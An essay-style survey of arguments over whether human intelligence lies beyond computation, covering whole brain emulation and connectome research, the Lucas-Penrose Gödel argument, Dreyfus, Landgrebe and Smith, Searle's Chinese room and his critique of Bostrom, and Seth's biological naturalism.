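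## Whether human thinking could lie beyond computation

Premise 1 could be true even if the brain doesn't compute, as long as a computer can reproduce whatever makes the brain intelligent. The most direct way to argue that it can is to imagine a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. If one worked, premise 1 would be true, even if nobody had settled what computation is or how thinking works.

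### The emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument like this:

- The human brain is a machine.
- We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If we emulate this machine, there will be artificial intelligence.

He concluded that artificial intelligence, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human, will exist within centuries unless something like a war or a decision to stop prevents people from building it. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see such a system within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

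When Chalmers calls the brain a machine, he means only that it is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and biology gives little reason to make an exception for the brain. Someone who denies that the brain is a machine must hold, roughly as Descartes did, that something non-physical helps produce our behaviour. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness isn't physical, but he sees little evidence that non-physical processes affect what the brain does. Even if they did, he adds, someone might be able to emulate them too.

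An emulation of a brain would be intelligent almost by definition. Chalmers uses the word "emulation" for a system that copies the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. Whether the emulation would also be conscious is a separate question.

Most of the doubt therefore falls on the claim that we will be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers's main reason for believing it is that a computer can simulate the physics of any machine as closely as you like. This is a good reason to think emulation is possible in principle, but it gives little reason to expect it. A human brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, and simulations of molecules usually advance about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time. Even with a single operation per atom per step, simulating one second of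 brain activity would take 10⁴¹ operations. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about three million billion years. Emulation is practical only if the model can leave out nearly all of this detail.

Chalmers's other reason is that biologists keep learning more about living machines and getting better at simulating them, with no apparent limit. This reason depends on their record so far, which is mixed.

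The argument also doesn't support premise 4. Chalmers points out that beyond a certain point, emulating brains better doesn't produce anything more intelligent than a brain.

### How much detail a model needs

The standard discussion of what a model can leave out is Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Its central idea is scale separation, which means that events at a larger scale don't depend on the details of a smaller one. An engineer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the electric currents in its circuits, because a slightly stronger current still counts as the same bit. In a turbulent fluid, however, small swirls keep feeding into large ones, and Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones.

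Nobody knows whether the brain is more like the computer or more like the fluid. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that if no level of detail short of the smallest were enough, whole brain emulation would be infeasible. They listed eleven levels at which someone might try, adapted from a list by the neuroscientist John Fiala:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Modules that process information, as in early AI programs |
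| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire) and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the neuron's membrane |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes |
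| 8 | The states of groups of proteins that work together |
| 9 | The positions of those groups inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models further down the list need more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works, because physicists know the mechanics of molecules well, while nobody can fully say what a brain region does. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought that somewhere between levels 4 and 6 would be enough. Two hoped that less detail would suffice, and two suspected that the first emulations would need level 8 or 9. The poll is weak evidence, but nobody has since produced anything much better. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still describes the question of which biological details matter as unresolved.

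The answer also depends on what the copy is for. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished an emulation of a particular person, which keeps most of that person's memories and skills, from a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever humans can learn. Premise 1 requires at most a species generic emulation.

Sandberg and Bostrom also believed that the builders wouldn't have to understand how the brain produces intelligence. They would need an inventory of its parts and a rule for how each part responds to the others, much as a person can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, said in a 2014 MIRI interview, *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, that the document wasn't really a roadmap because it dealt almost entirely with collecting data on the brain's structure. It didn't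 explicitly address system identification, which means working out the rules of an unknown system from how it behaves. A scan of dead tissue shows where a synapse is, but researchers also need to know what it does.

### Worms, flies and mice

The history of worm models supports Koene. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has about 300 neurons. In 1986, the biologist John White and his colleagues published its connectome, or wiring diagram, after fifteen years of tracing nerve fibres by hand through electron microscope images. The diagram showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let electric current pass directly between cells. Four decades later, sceptics still complain that there is no convincing digital worm, according to the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

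The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, which volunteers and researchers began in 2011. Its model joins simulated neurons to a simulated body that can crawl. The simulated worm can't yet find food by smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn, all of which real worms do. OpenWorm's builders knew how the worm's neurons connect, but they had recordings for only a few of its ion channels and guessed the rest from related channels in other animals. Signals also ran only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons received no feedback from the body's movements.

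BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, closes that loop. Its simulated worm senses its surroundings and moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. However, it includes only 136 neurons, and the researchers checked just five against electrical recordings from living cells. The wiring diagram alone didn't determine what the synapses do, so they had a computer search for synapse properties that would reproduce the activity seen in real worms. This method is reasonable, but it means that much of the model comes from fitting it to that activity.

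The diagram isn't enough, partly because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts and leaves out signals that travel outside the connections. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head while recording from the others, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the wiring. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift to cells with which the releasing neuron has no synapse. The worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes them.

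Another approach is to ignore the biology and train an artificial neural network to predict the worm's brain activity. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with recordings from 284 worms, and the predictions stayed accurate for about twenty seconds. Doubling the training data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting about two minutes of activity would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

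Work on flies has gone better than the results from the worm would suggest. Researchers now have complete connectomes of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, more than 400 times as many as the worm has in its whole body. Whole-brain models based on these connectomes have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what certain circuits do when the fly feeds or grooms. One likely reason for the difference is that the worm is unusually hard to model, since few of its neurons seem to fire spikes and it relies unusually heavily on chemical signals outside its synapses. Still, predicting the circuits for feeding and grooming falls far short of reproducing a fly, which also courts, fights, navigates and remembers.

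The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in comparable detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. It holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the tracing. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million. Having people check the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion, though newer AI methods have since made the checking much cheaper. The total cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping all 86 billion human neurons would cost over $8 trillion. That rate is optimistic because human neurons are much larger.

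Computing power is less of an obstacle to simulating a brain than the lack of data. To test large computers, researchers have already run simulations of simplified neurons at close to the scale of a human brain. For models of mammal brains, Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the links between processors are now tighter limits than processing speed, and that the lack of data is a more basic limit than either. Nobody has recorded from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling the individual cells apart. In mammals this may stay out of reach for a long time, because physical constraints limit how many neurons anyone can record in a living brain. Researchers would then have to infer what each part does from how it looks, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

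By late 2025 nobody had emulated the whole brain of any animal. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen eventually, and that it is probably a few decades away. That estimate deserves some suspicion. The Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, produced useful tools but missed several of its original goals, and the EU later put about €1 billion into the Human Brain Project, which took on related goals. Chalmers's estimate of "within centuries" is much safer. Nothing in this record suggests that a worm or a fly does anything a computer couldn't imitate. Missing data and missing mechanisms explain the models' shortcomings well enough.

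### Uncomputable, infeasible and unpredictable

People who argue that thinking lies beyond computation often run together three claims.

A problem is *uncomputable* if no program could solve it, however long it ran. For example, Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

A problem is computable but *infeasible* if a program could solve it only with an absurd amount of time or memory. A computer could find the perfect chess move by following every possible game to its end, but there are far too many games. Emulating a brain atom by atom is infeasible in the same way.

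A system can also be feasible to model but unpredictable in detail. Meteorologists have good models of the atmosphere, but they can't predict whether it will be raining on a particular street at three o'clock a month from now.

If human intelligence depended on something uncomputable, premise 1 would be false. If emulating a brain were possible in principle but infeasible in practice, engineers couldn't copy brains, but a computer might reach the same abilities by a method that needs less computation. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without finding the perfect move. If brains were merely unpredictable in detail, that would matter very little, because building something equally clever doesn't require predicting what a particular person will say.

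An opponent of premise 1 has to show that intelligence depends on an uncomputable process. Finding such a process somewhere in the brain would not be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that emulation could still succeed if the uncomputable part made no relevant difference to behaviour.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, thought they had found such a process in mathematics. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a machine could produce theorems one after another. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that F can't prove. Roughly, G states that F doesn't prove G. Since F doesn't prove G, G is true.

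Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, gives a short version of the argument that Lucas and Penrose built on this. Applied to a mathematician called Anna, it goes:

1. Suppose Anna's mind is a computer, so that some formal system F proves exactly the mathematical truths that she can come to know.
2. If F is consistent, it can't prove its Gödel sentence G.
3. Anna can come to know that G is true.
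4. So Anna can know something that F can't prove, which contradicts the supposition.

The same reasoning applies to any other system that someone might propose in place of F, so Anna's mind can't be a computer.

The mistake is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional just as Anna can. To conclude that G is true, Anna also has to know that F is consistent. Because F captures all her mathematical reasoning, she has to know that her own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So if Anna is a computer, she can't prove that F is consistent either. Lucas and Penrose have to assume that she can do better than F, which is close to what they were trying to show.

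Mathematicians have a mixed record of judging whether their own systems are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years on a system of logic meant as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

There are also simple systems whose Gödel sentences nobody can currently judge. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it or found an exception. Suppose the conjecture is added to ordinary arithmetic as an axiom. If there is an exception, checking every pair of smaller primes proves it within arithmetic, so the new system contradicts itself. If there is no exception, the system is consistent. Nobody can therefore know whether its Gödel sentence is true without finding out whether the conjecture is true. Perhaps someone will, but it is hard to believe that people can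 judge the Gödel sentence of every consistent system, as step 3 requires.

Penrose knew about this difficulty, and his more careful conclusion was that mathematicians don't use an algorithm that they could *know* to be sound. A computationalist can accept this, and it may well be true. If Anna's brain runs an algorithm, it is probably an enormously complicated one, shaped by evolution and schooling, and we shouldn't expect her to be able to inspect it and certify that it never errs. Penrose found this account of mathematical insight unbelievable, but that is a judgement of plausibility, which Gödel's theorem doesn't support.

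Even a sound version of the Gödel argument would apply to few uses of intelligence, because hardly any involve recognising Gödel sentences. Simon points out that people might know some truths that no computer could prove and still get by in the world using only computable abilities.

Penrose also needs a physical process that could give Anna her special ability, and he looked for one in quantum physics. He needs new physics that no computer could simulate, because a computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, though extremely slowly. Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right, the brain is still a mechanical system, so engineers could build an artificial one that uses the same process. This defends the possibility of artificial intelligence but gives up premise 1. The resulting machine wouldn't be a computer in the usual sense, so forecasts based on the growth of ordinary computing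 power wouldn't apply to it.

### Dreyfus on skill

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and its later editions, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A learner driver may change gear at a certain speed because her instructor told her to. After ten years she changes gear when it feels right, and often can't say what prompted her. In Simon's summary, Dreyfus thought that computers might know *that* something is so, but would never know *how* to do things.

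The argument has roughly three premises: computers can act only on explicit facts and rules, skilled people don't act on these, and nobody could write down enough of them to replace the skill. The reason given for the third is that the relevant facts depend on the situation, and rules for picking out those facts would need further rules to apply them.

Dreyfus mainly criticized symbolic AI, the dominant approach of the time. Its programs represented the world in statements such as "a cup is a container" and applied handwritten rules to them. Some worked well on narrow problems, but they failed in ways no child would when a situation called for common sense. Dreyfus was largely right about this weakness, and he recognized it earlier than most.

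The premise about what computers can do has aged badly. A neural network that has learned to read handwriting from examples contains no human-written rule about what a 7 looks like. The computer still follows rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and they would be the same if the network were learning to recognise cats. Dreyfus's observations about drivers show that people don't follow rules about *driving*, but rules could still describe what each neuron does, and a computer could follow those.

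Chalmers notes that Dreyfus denied that the brain is a rule-following system of symbols, but allowed that it may be a machine that works as neural networks do. By the 1992 edition, Dreyfus doubted that networks would generalise from their examples as people do unless they shared much of our bodies and needs. This claim is about what a machine would need in order to learn, and it could be true even if everything the brain does is computable. The fluency language models have gained from text without a body is some evidence against the claim, though a model that can describe how to ride a bicycle hasn't thereby learned to ride one.

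### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the world and the brain are both too complex for any computer, including one running a neural network, to model well enough. As Simon (2023) explains in a review of the book, AI systems are models fitted to data, and such models can only roughly approximate a complex system that is always changing. That is why you don't know whether it will rain next Saturday and can't reliably beat the stock market. Yet people manage to live in this world, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that human intelligence must work in some other way.

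They define complexity strictly. A complex system gains and loses parts, and even kinds of parts, and how the parts interact depends on their kind. Several physical forces act in it together. An outside source of energy keeps it from settling down, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. Averaging over its possible states doesn't predict what it will do next. It is also chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow into large ones. A system doesn't qualify just because its equations have no exact solution. The motions of several bodies under gravity generally have no such solution, but NASA can approximate them well enough to collect a sample from an asteroid 200 million miles away and bring it home.

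In his 2024 paper, Simon reconstructs two arguments from the book. Both use the phrase "adequate and synoptic" for a model that someone could use to engineer or emulate a system, with predictions accurate enough for the purpose. The first is the coping argument:

1. Computers can't adequately and synoptically model some complex systems.
2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope if and only if we adequately and synoptically model some of those systems, namely the ones around us.
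4. So our brains are not computers.

The emulation argument shares its opening premise but turns to the brain itself:

1. Computers can't adequately and synoptically model some complex systems.
2. Our brains are systems of that kind.
3. If nobody can adequately and synoptically model our brains, nobody can emulate them on a computer faithfully enough for whole brain emulation.
4. If nobody can emulate them that faithfully, our brains are not computers.
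5. So our brains are not computers.

Landgrebe and Smith give a short argument for the shared premise. They say everything a computer runs is built from simple logical operations, so a computer can only model a simple, logical system. Simon answers that this confuses the process inside the machine with what that process models. A computer can also run programs that are themselves complex. In the Game of Life, a few fixed rules decide which squares on a grid are "alive" at each step, and often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it.

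In their longer argument, they review the known kinds of mathematical model and conclude that none is good enough for systems this complex. Simon accepts the premise on this basis but notes that it isn't clear which limit the argument establishes. Mathematicians have proved that some questions about complex systems are uncomputable. Others are probably computable but infeasible, and nobody has shown that an intelligent creature would have to answer either kind.

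Simon replies that one of the coping argument's premises fails whichever way "cope" is understood. If it means doing as well as someone who had accurate models of the weather, the markets and other people, we don't cope. We pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, lose money on shares and offend our friends by accident. If it means getting by as well as people actually do, we certainly cope, but rules of thumb and rough statistics may be enough for that, and computers can use both.

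This reply is convincing, but Landgrebe and Smith could still say that people handle some complex things, such as conversation, far better than rough rules would allow. In 2021 they argued that language models fail to capture context and nuance. Simon answered in 2024 that these systems were remarkably sensitive to context, despite their limits. They have improved a good deal since then. Simon also questions whether complexity could explain our success at all, since a hurricane is also complex and chaotic but isn't good at surviving.

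### What weather models can and can't do

The emulation argument fails for a different reason, which weather models illustrate. These models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. They are good models of weather, producing fronts, jet streams and storms even when started from a state the real atmosphere has never been in. But a forecast started from this morning's measurements is useful for a week or two at most, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

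Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An initial error of 0.1 degrees becomes 3.2 degrees after ten days and more than 100 degrees after three weeks, by which time the forecast is worthless. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days. This limit applies to predicting one particular sequence of weather, but the model can still produce weather of the right kind.

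Simon draws the same distinction for brains. If whole brain emulation means a perfect mimic of one person, which makes every choice that person would make, he accepts that complexity may rule it out. But then the argument's last step fails, because a computer could have human-level intelligence without being a replica of anyone. If emulation means only producing a mind of the right general kind, nobody has shown that complexity rules it out. His comparison is the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that people made music with even though it couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer.

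He could have conceded less. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, so no emulation could match a brain's activity exactly for long. But real brains are also noisy, and people still think sensibly. If a model's errors are smaller than the noise, nobody could distinguish its behaviour from something the original brain might have done. Suppose Anna struggles to choose between two jobs and takes the first, but would have taken the second if the noise in her neurons had been slightly different. An emulation that takes the second job has behaved as Anna might have. By this standard, chaos doesn't even rule out emulating a particular person.

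The comparison with weather has a weakness, because almost any set of winds and temperatures counts as weather, but most ways of wiring a hundred billion neurons together don't produce intelligence. A brain model with slightly wrong synapses might therefore produce seizures, even though a weather model with slightly wrong physics still produces storms. The risk depends on how much error a brain can tolerate, and the evidence is fairly encouraging. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and both still crawl, feed and find their way around. People lose neurons throughout their lives and mostly stay intelligent. However, growth and learning keep a living brain working as its parts change. A model's errors could all push in the same direction, and nothing would correct them unless the model also copied that growth and learning.

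## Whether intelligence requires understanding, consciousness or a living body

The forecast of superintelligent machines is about what machines will be able to do. Even if a computer could do everything a brain does, many people would still deny that it understood, felt or wanted anything. They could be right and the forecast could still come true, unless machines can't perform as well without understanding, feelings or desires.

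In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth treats intelligence and consciousness as different kinds of thing. He takes intelligence to be what a system can do, and borrows a definition of it as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Consciousness is mainly about having experiences rather than doing things. On the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. By that definition, a bat is probably conscious and a stone probably isn't.

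Understanding seems to fall between the two, since we test for it by what people can do but usually think it involves more than that. The most famous argument that computers lack it is Searle's Chinese room.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, brains, and programs* in response to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

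Some people claimed that a program like this literally understood the story. Searle called their view "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program really has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", on which computers are merely useful tools for studying the mind. To test the strong claim, he imagined doing the computer's job himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is alone in a locked room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes.
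2. They give him a third batch, and more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
3. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.
4. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.
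5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

Searle in the room does what the computer does, so if he can run the program without understanding the story, running the program isn't enough for understanding. As he put it, a program has syntax but no semantics: it has rules for handling symbols, but the symbols don't mean anything to the machine. The machine lacks *intentionality*, the feature of mental states that makes them about something. For example, the belief that it is raining is about the weather.

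Searle had already tried the argument on AI researchers, and he published their replies with his answers. According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and scraps of paper does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. If someone says a second system inside his head understands it, he replies that this system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

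This answer is weaker than Searle thought. One computer can imitate another, and the imitated machine, though it exists entirely inside the host, can run programs that the host can't run directly. So a system inside a man might have abilities that he lacks. But Searle was right that the system's good answers are the only reason to credit it with understanding, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

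In the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle noted that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before.

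The brain simulator reply is the closest to premise 1. In it, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the story. Searle imagined a man doing this with water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, and the man follows the rulebook to open the correct valves. The right answers come out, but Searle thought it absurd that the man, the pipes or the two together understood Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of firing but lack the brain's "causal powers", its capacity to produce mental states. No one expects a simulation of lactation to produce milk, and he thought understanding was as likely as lactation to depend on biochemistry.

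Many readers share Searle's intuition that the pipes don't understand Chinese, but it is hard to know how much to trust it. A working version would need hundreds of trillions of connections, and nobody has experience with such an object. A single neuron doesn't understand Chinese either, and it isn't obvious from looking at a brain that a large number of neurons would.

Searle said that a machine could obviously think, since we are machines, and that Martians with a different chemistry might think too. He also accepted that if a robot behaved just like a person, we couldn't resist crediting it with a mind until we learned that it was only running a program.

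In every version of the Chinese room thought experiment, the answers are assumed to be as good as a native speaker's. Searle wrote that a system could have "human capacities in some realm without having any intentionality at all", and gave his desk adding machine as an example. So the Chinese room is no evidence that computers will fail at anything. It isn't evidence that they will succeed either, because imagining a perfect rulebook doesn't show that anyone can write one.

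### Searle's case against Bostrom

In October 2014 Searle used similar reasoning against Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review for the *New York Review of Books*. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle's conclusion that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us are "not a real danger", because they would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

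The review relies on a distinction between things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, and things that exist only relative to an observer, such as money, which depends on people treating it as money. COVE's summary of the review, *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, explains that Searle put human consciousness in the first group and whatever a computer seems to know in the second. When a computer adds 2 and 2 and prints 4, the result means something only because a person can read it. If a machine's beliefs and desires exist only relative to its users, it has none of its own, so in Searle's sense it isn't intelligent, let alone superintelligent. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, draws the practical conclusion that since computers have no will, the only danger is that people will misuse them, as they can misuse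 fire or nuclear reactions.

Bostrom, however, defined superintelligence by cognitive performance, and in 1997 he explicitly left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Suppose the rulebook in Searle's room produced better chip designs, legal arguments and medical diagnoses than any human expert. Bostrom would call the room superintelligent and Searle would say it had no intelligence. They would disagree about the meaning of "intelligence" and about the room's inner life, but they would expect the same results. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, credits Searle's review with drawing out real ambiguities in our concepts of mind but finds that it scarcely engages with Bostrom's ideas. That criticism seems fair on the question of what machines will be able to do.

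A machine can act without desires, although it is natural to think otherwise, which makes Searle's point about motivation more interesting. A chess program can find good moves and block yours without wanting to win. A thermostat keeps the room warm even if, as Searle insisted, it has no beliefs. A computer's output doesn't always need a reader either. An autopilot's calculations move an aircraft's control surfaces whether or not anyone looks at the numbers, just as the symbols that Searle hands out inside the robot move its legs.

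Searle could still be right that a computer has no will of its own and that nobody could sensibly blame it for anything. But to show that it couldn't be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, he would have needed to argue that some tasks are impossible without real beliefs and desires. His Chinese room thought experiment can't support that claim, because it assumes a system that does its task perfectly without them.

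### Seth on life and consciousness

Searle called his own position biological naturalism, and Seth now uses the term for the claim that only living things, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He also writes that today's AI systems are "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways", and will surely get smarter.

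He argues, in part, that people expect consciousness to arrive with intelligence for bad reasons. We think of ourselves as special and know we are both conscious and intelligent, so we assume the two go together. When a machine uses language, which seems distinctively human, we tend to credit it with other human qualities too.

He also doubts that running the right computation would be enough for consciousness. A well-known argument that it would be enough is based on a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems odd to suppose that consciousness fades along the way. Seth answers that such chips may be impossible. Neurons communicate partly through nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, and the philosopher Rosa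 Cao points out that silicon replacements would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. A 2023 study also found that some spikes help protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals. The same pulse that carries a signal may also help keep the cell alive, so it is hard to separate what the brain does from what it is made of.

Seth's positive argument starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, and that what we perceive is its best guess about their causes. Some of these predictions are about the body itself and serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions are perceptions of how this regulation is going, which would explain why they feel good or bad. Even single cells need to stay alive, and they continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries, a process biologists call *autopoiesis*,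 or self-production. A computer doesn't produce itself, just as a car factory makes cars but not itself.

This is mostly an account of consciousness, and Seth says his positive arguments apply to consciousness specifically, not to everything the brain does. He thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may itself be intelligent, because intelligence is broadly about doing things. He also raises a "more provocative" possibility, that some of the processes behind intelligence might never run well enough on silicon, but he gives much less support for it. He cites the biologist Michael Levin's view that living material gives access to distinctive kinds of competence, and adds that having a body might help in ways that would be difficult to simulate.

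One of Seth's own examples suggests why even a close tie between function and material may not matter much here. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used a procedure modelled on evolution to configure chips with rearrangeable circuits. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components were relative to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. Nobody could have relied on one of these circuits to work on another chip. But in Thompson's best-known experiment the circuit had to tell two tones apart, which an ordinary program can do on almost any computer.

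### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru accept that the brain computes, but say that it computes in a way that today's computers don't. They call their view biological computationalism. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), a summary in their own words, gives biological computation three properties:

- It is *hybrid*. Neurons fire in separate spikes, but they do so among continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations, and each affects the other.
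- It is *scale-inseparable*. Ion channels, dendrites, circuits and whole-brain activity all influence one another, with no clean boundary between an algorithm and the hardware that runs it. To change the hardware is to change the computation.
- It is *metabolically grounded*. The brain has very little energy to spend, and this affects what it can represent, how it learns and which patterns of activity are stable.

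*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate", whereas a digital computer is a stack of separate levels, each "abstracting away the one beneath".

Milinkovic and Aru's theory is about consciousness, although they sometimes extend it to "mind-like cognition". They don't claim that only carbon-based life can be conscious, since another material might support the same style of computation. They argue that making digital systems more capable may not make them more like minds, but they don't say that these systems have reached a limit.

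*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru haven't fully established why the three properties should be part of what consciousness is. The properties might merely be how evolution happened to produce it. The objection applies more strongly to anyone who extends the theory to intelligence. Milinkovic and Aru describe the tight coupling between levels as a way to save energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a machine that draws a megawatt has fifty thousand times as much power. If the coupling is a solution to a shortage of energy, such a machine may not need it and may be able to use a cleaner but more wasteful design.

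The theory is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to copy a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap depended on finding a level of detail below which an emulation could ignore everything, and scale-inseparability means that no such level exists, or that it is very far down. Whether the theory is right is partly an empirical question. Seth describes new measures of whether a higher level of a system is "closed", meaning that knowing the finer details wouldn't help predict what happens at that level. Engineers design computers to be closed in this way, and neuroscientists could use such measures to find out how far the same is true of the brain.

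### Bodily needs, goals and common sense

So far the biological views leave plenty of room for a machine that is very intelligent and feels nothing. A more ambitious argument, which draws on the same ideas, tries to close that gap:

1. To be intelligent across many domains, a system must pick out the few facts that matter from the countless ones that don't.
2. What matters depends on what the system needs.
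3. Only something that has to keep itself alive has needs of its own.
4. A computer doesn't have to keep itself alive.
5. So a computer can't be intelligent across many domains, except by borrowing its sense of what matters from people.

Bishop and Nasuto defend something close to the third step. They hold that norms, by which things can go well or badly for a system, come from its "metabolic investment in its own continued existence". They think wiring living neurons into a computer wouldn't help, because the norms belong to the whole organism. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports a similar point from Aru and his colleagues, that language models lack the "skin in the game" that connects a brain's picture of the world to its body's needs. Both are writing about consciousness, but the thought extends easily to common sense. A parent packing for a day out with a baby thinks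 of nappies, milk and a hat without going through everything in the house, because she knows what it is like to be hungry, wet or cold. Dreyfus similarly suspected that, to generalise as we do, machines would need something like our bodies and needs.

Some clinical evidence supports the view that intelligence requires a body. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, called Elliot, who lost part of his frontal lobes after surgery for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt very little emotion and could no longer manage his life. He might spend an afternoon deciding how to sort his papers. Damasio proposed that bodily feelings normally mark some options as good or bad before we have thought them through, and that without these feelings Elliot couldn't tell what was worth his attention.

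This is probably the best argument that intelligence can't be separated from life, but it proves less than it seems to. Elliot's troubles suggest that people use bodily feelings to set priorities. They don't show that nothing else could serve that purpose, and his test results show how much ability can survive without them. The third step also confuses having needs with having goals. A navigation program has no need to reach Edinburgh, but once someone enters it as the destination, a closed bridge on the route is relevant and one in Cornwall isn't. Even for people, much of what is relevant has nothing to do with the body. Whether a lemma is useful to a mathematician depends on the theorem she is trying to prove.

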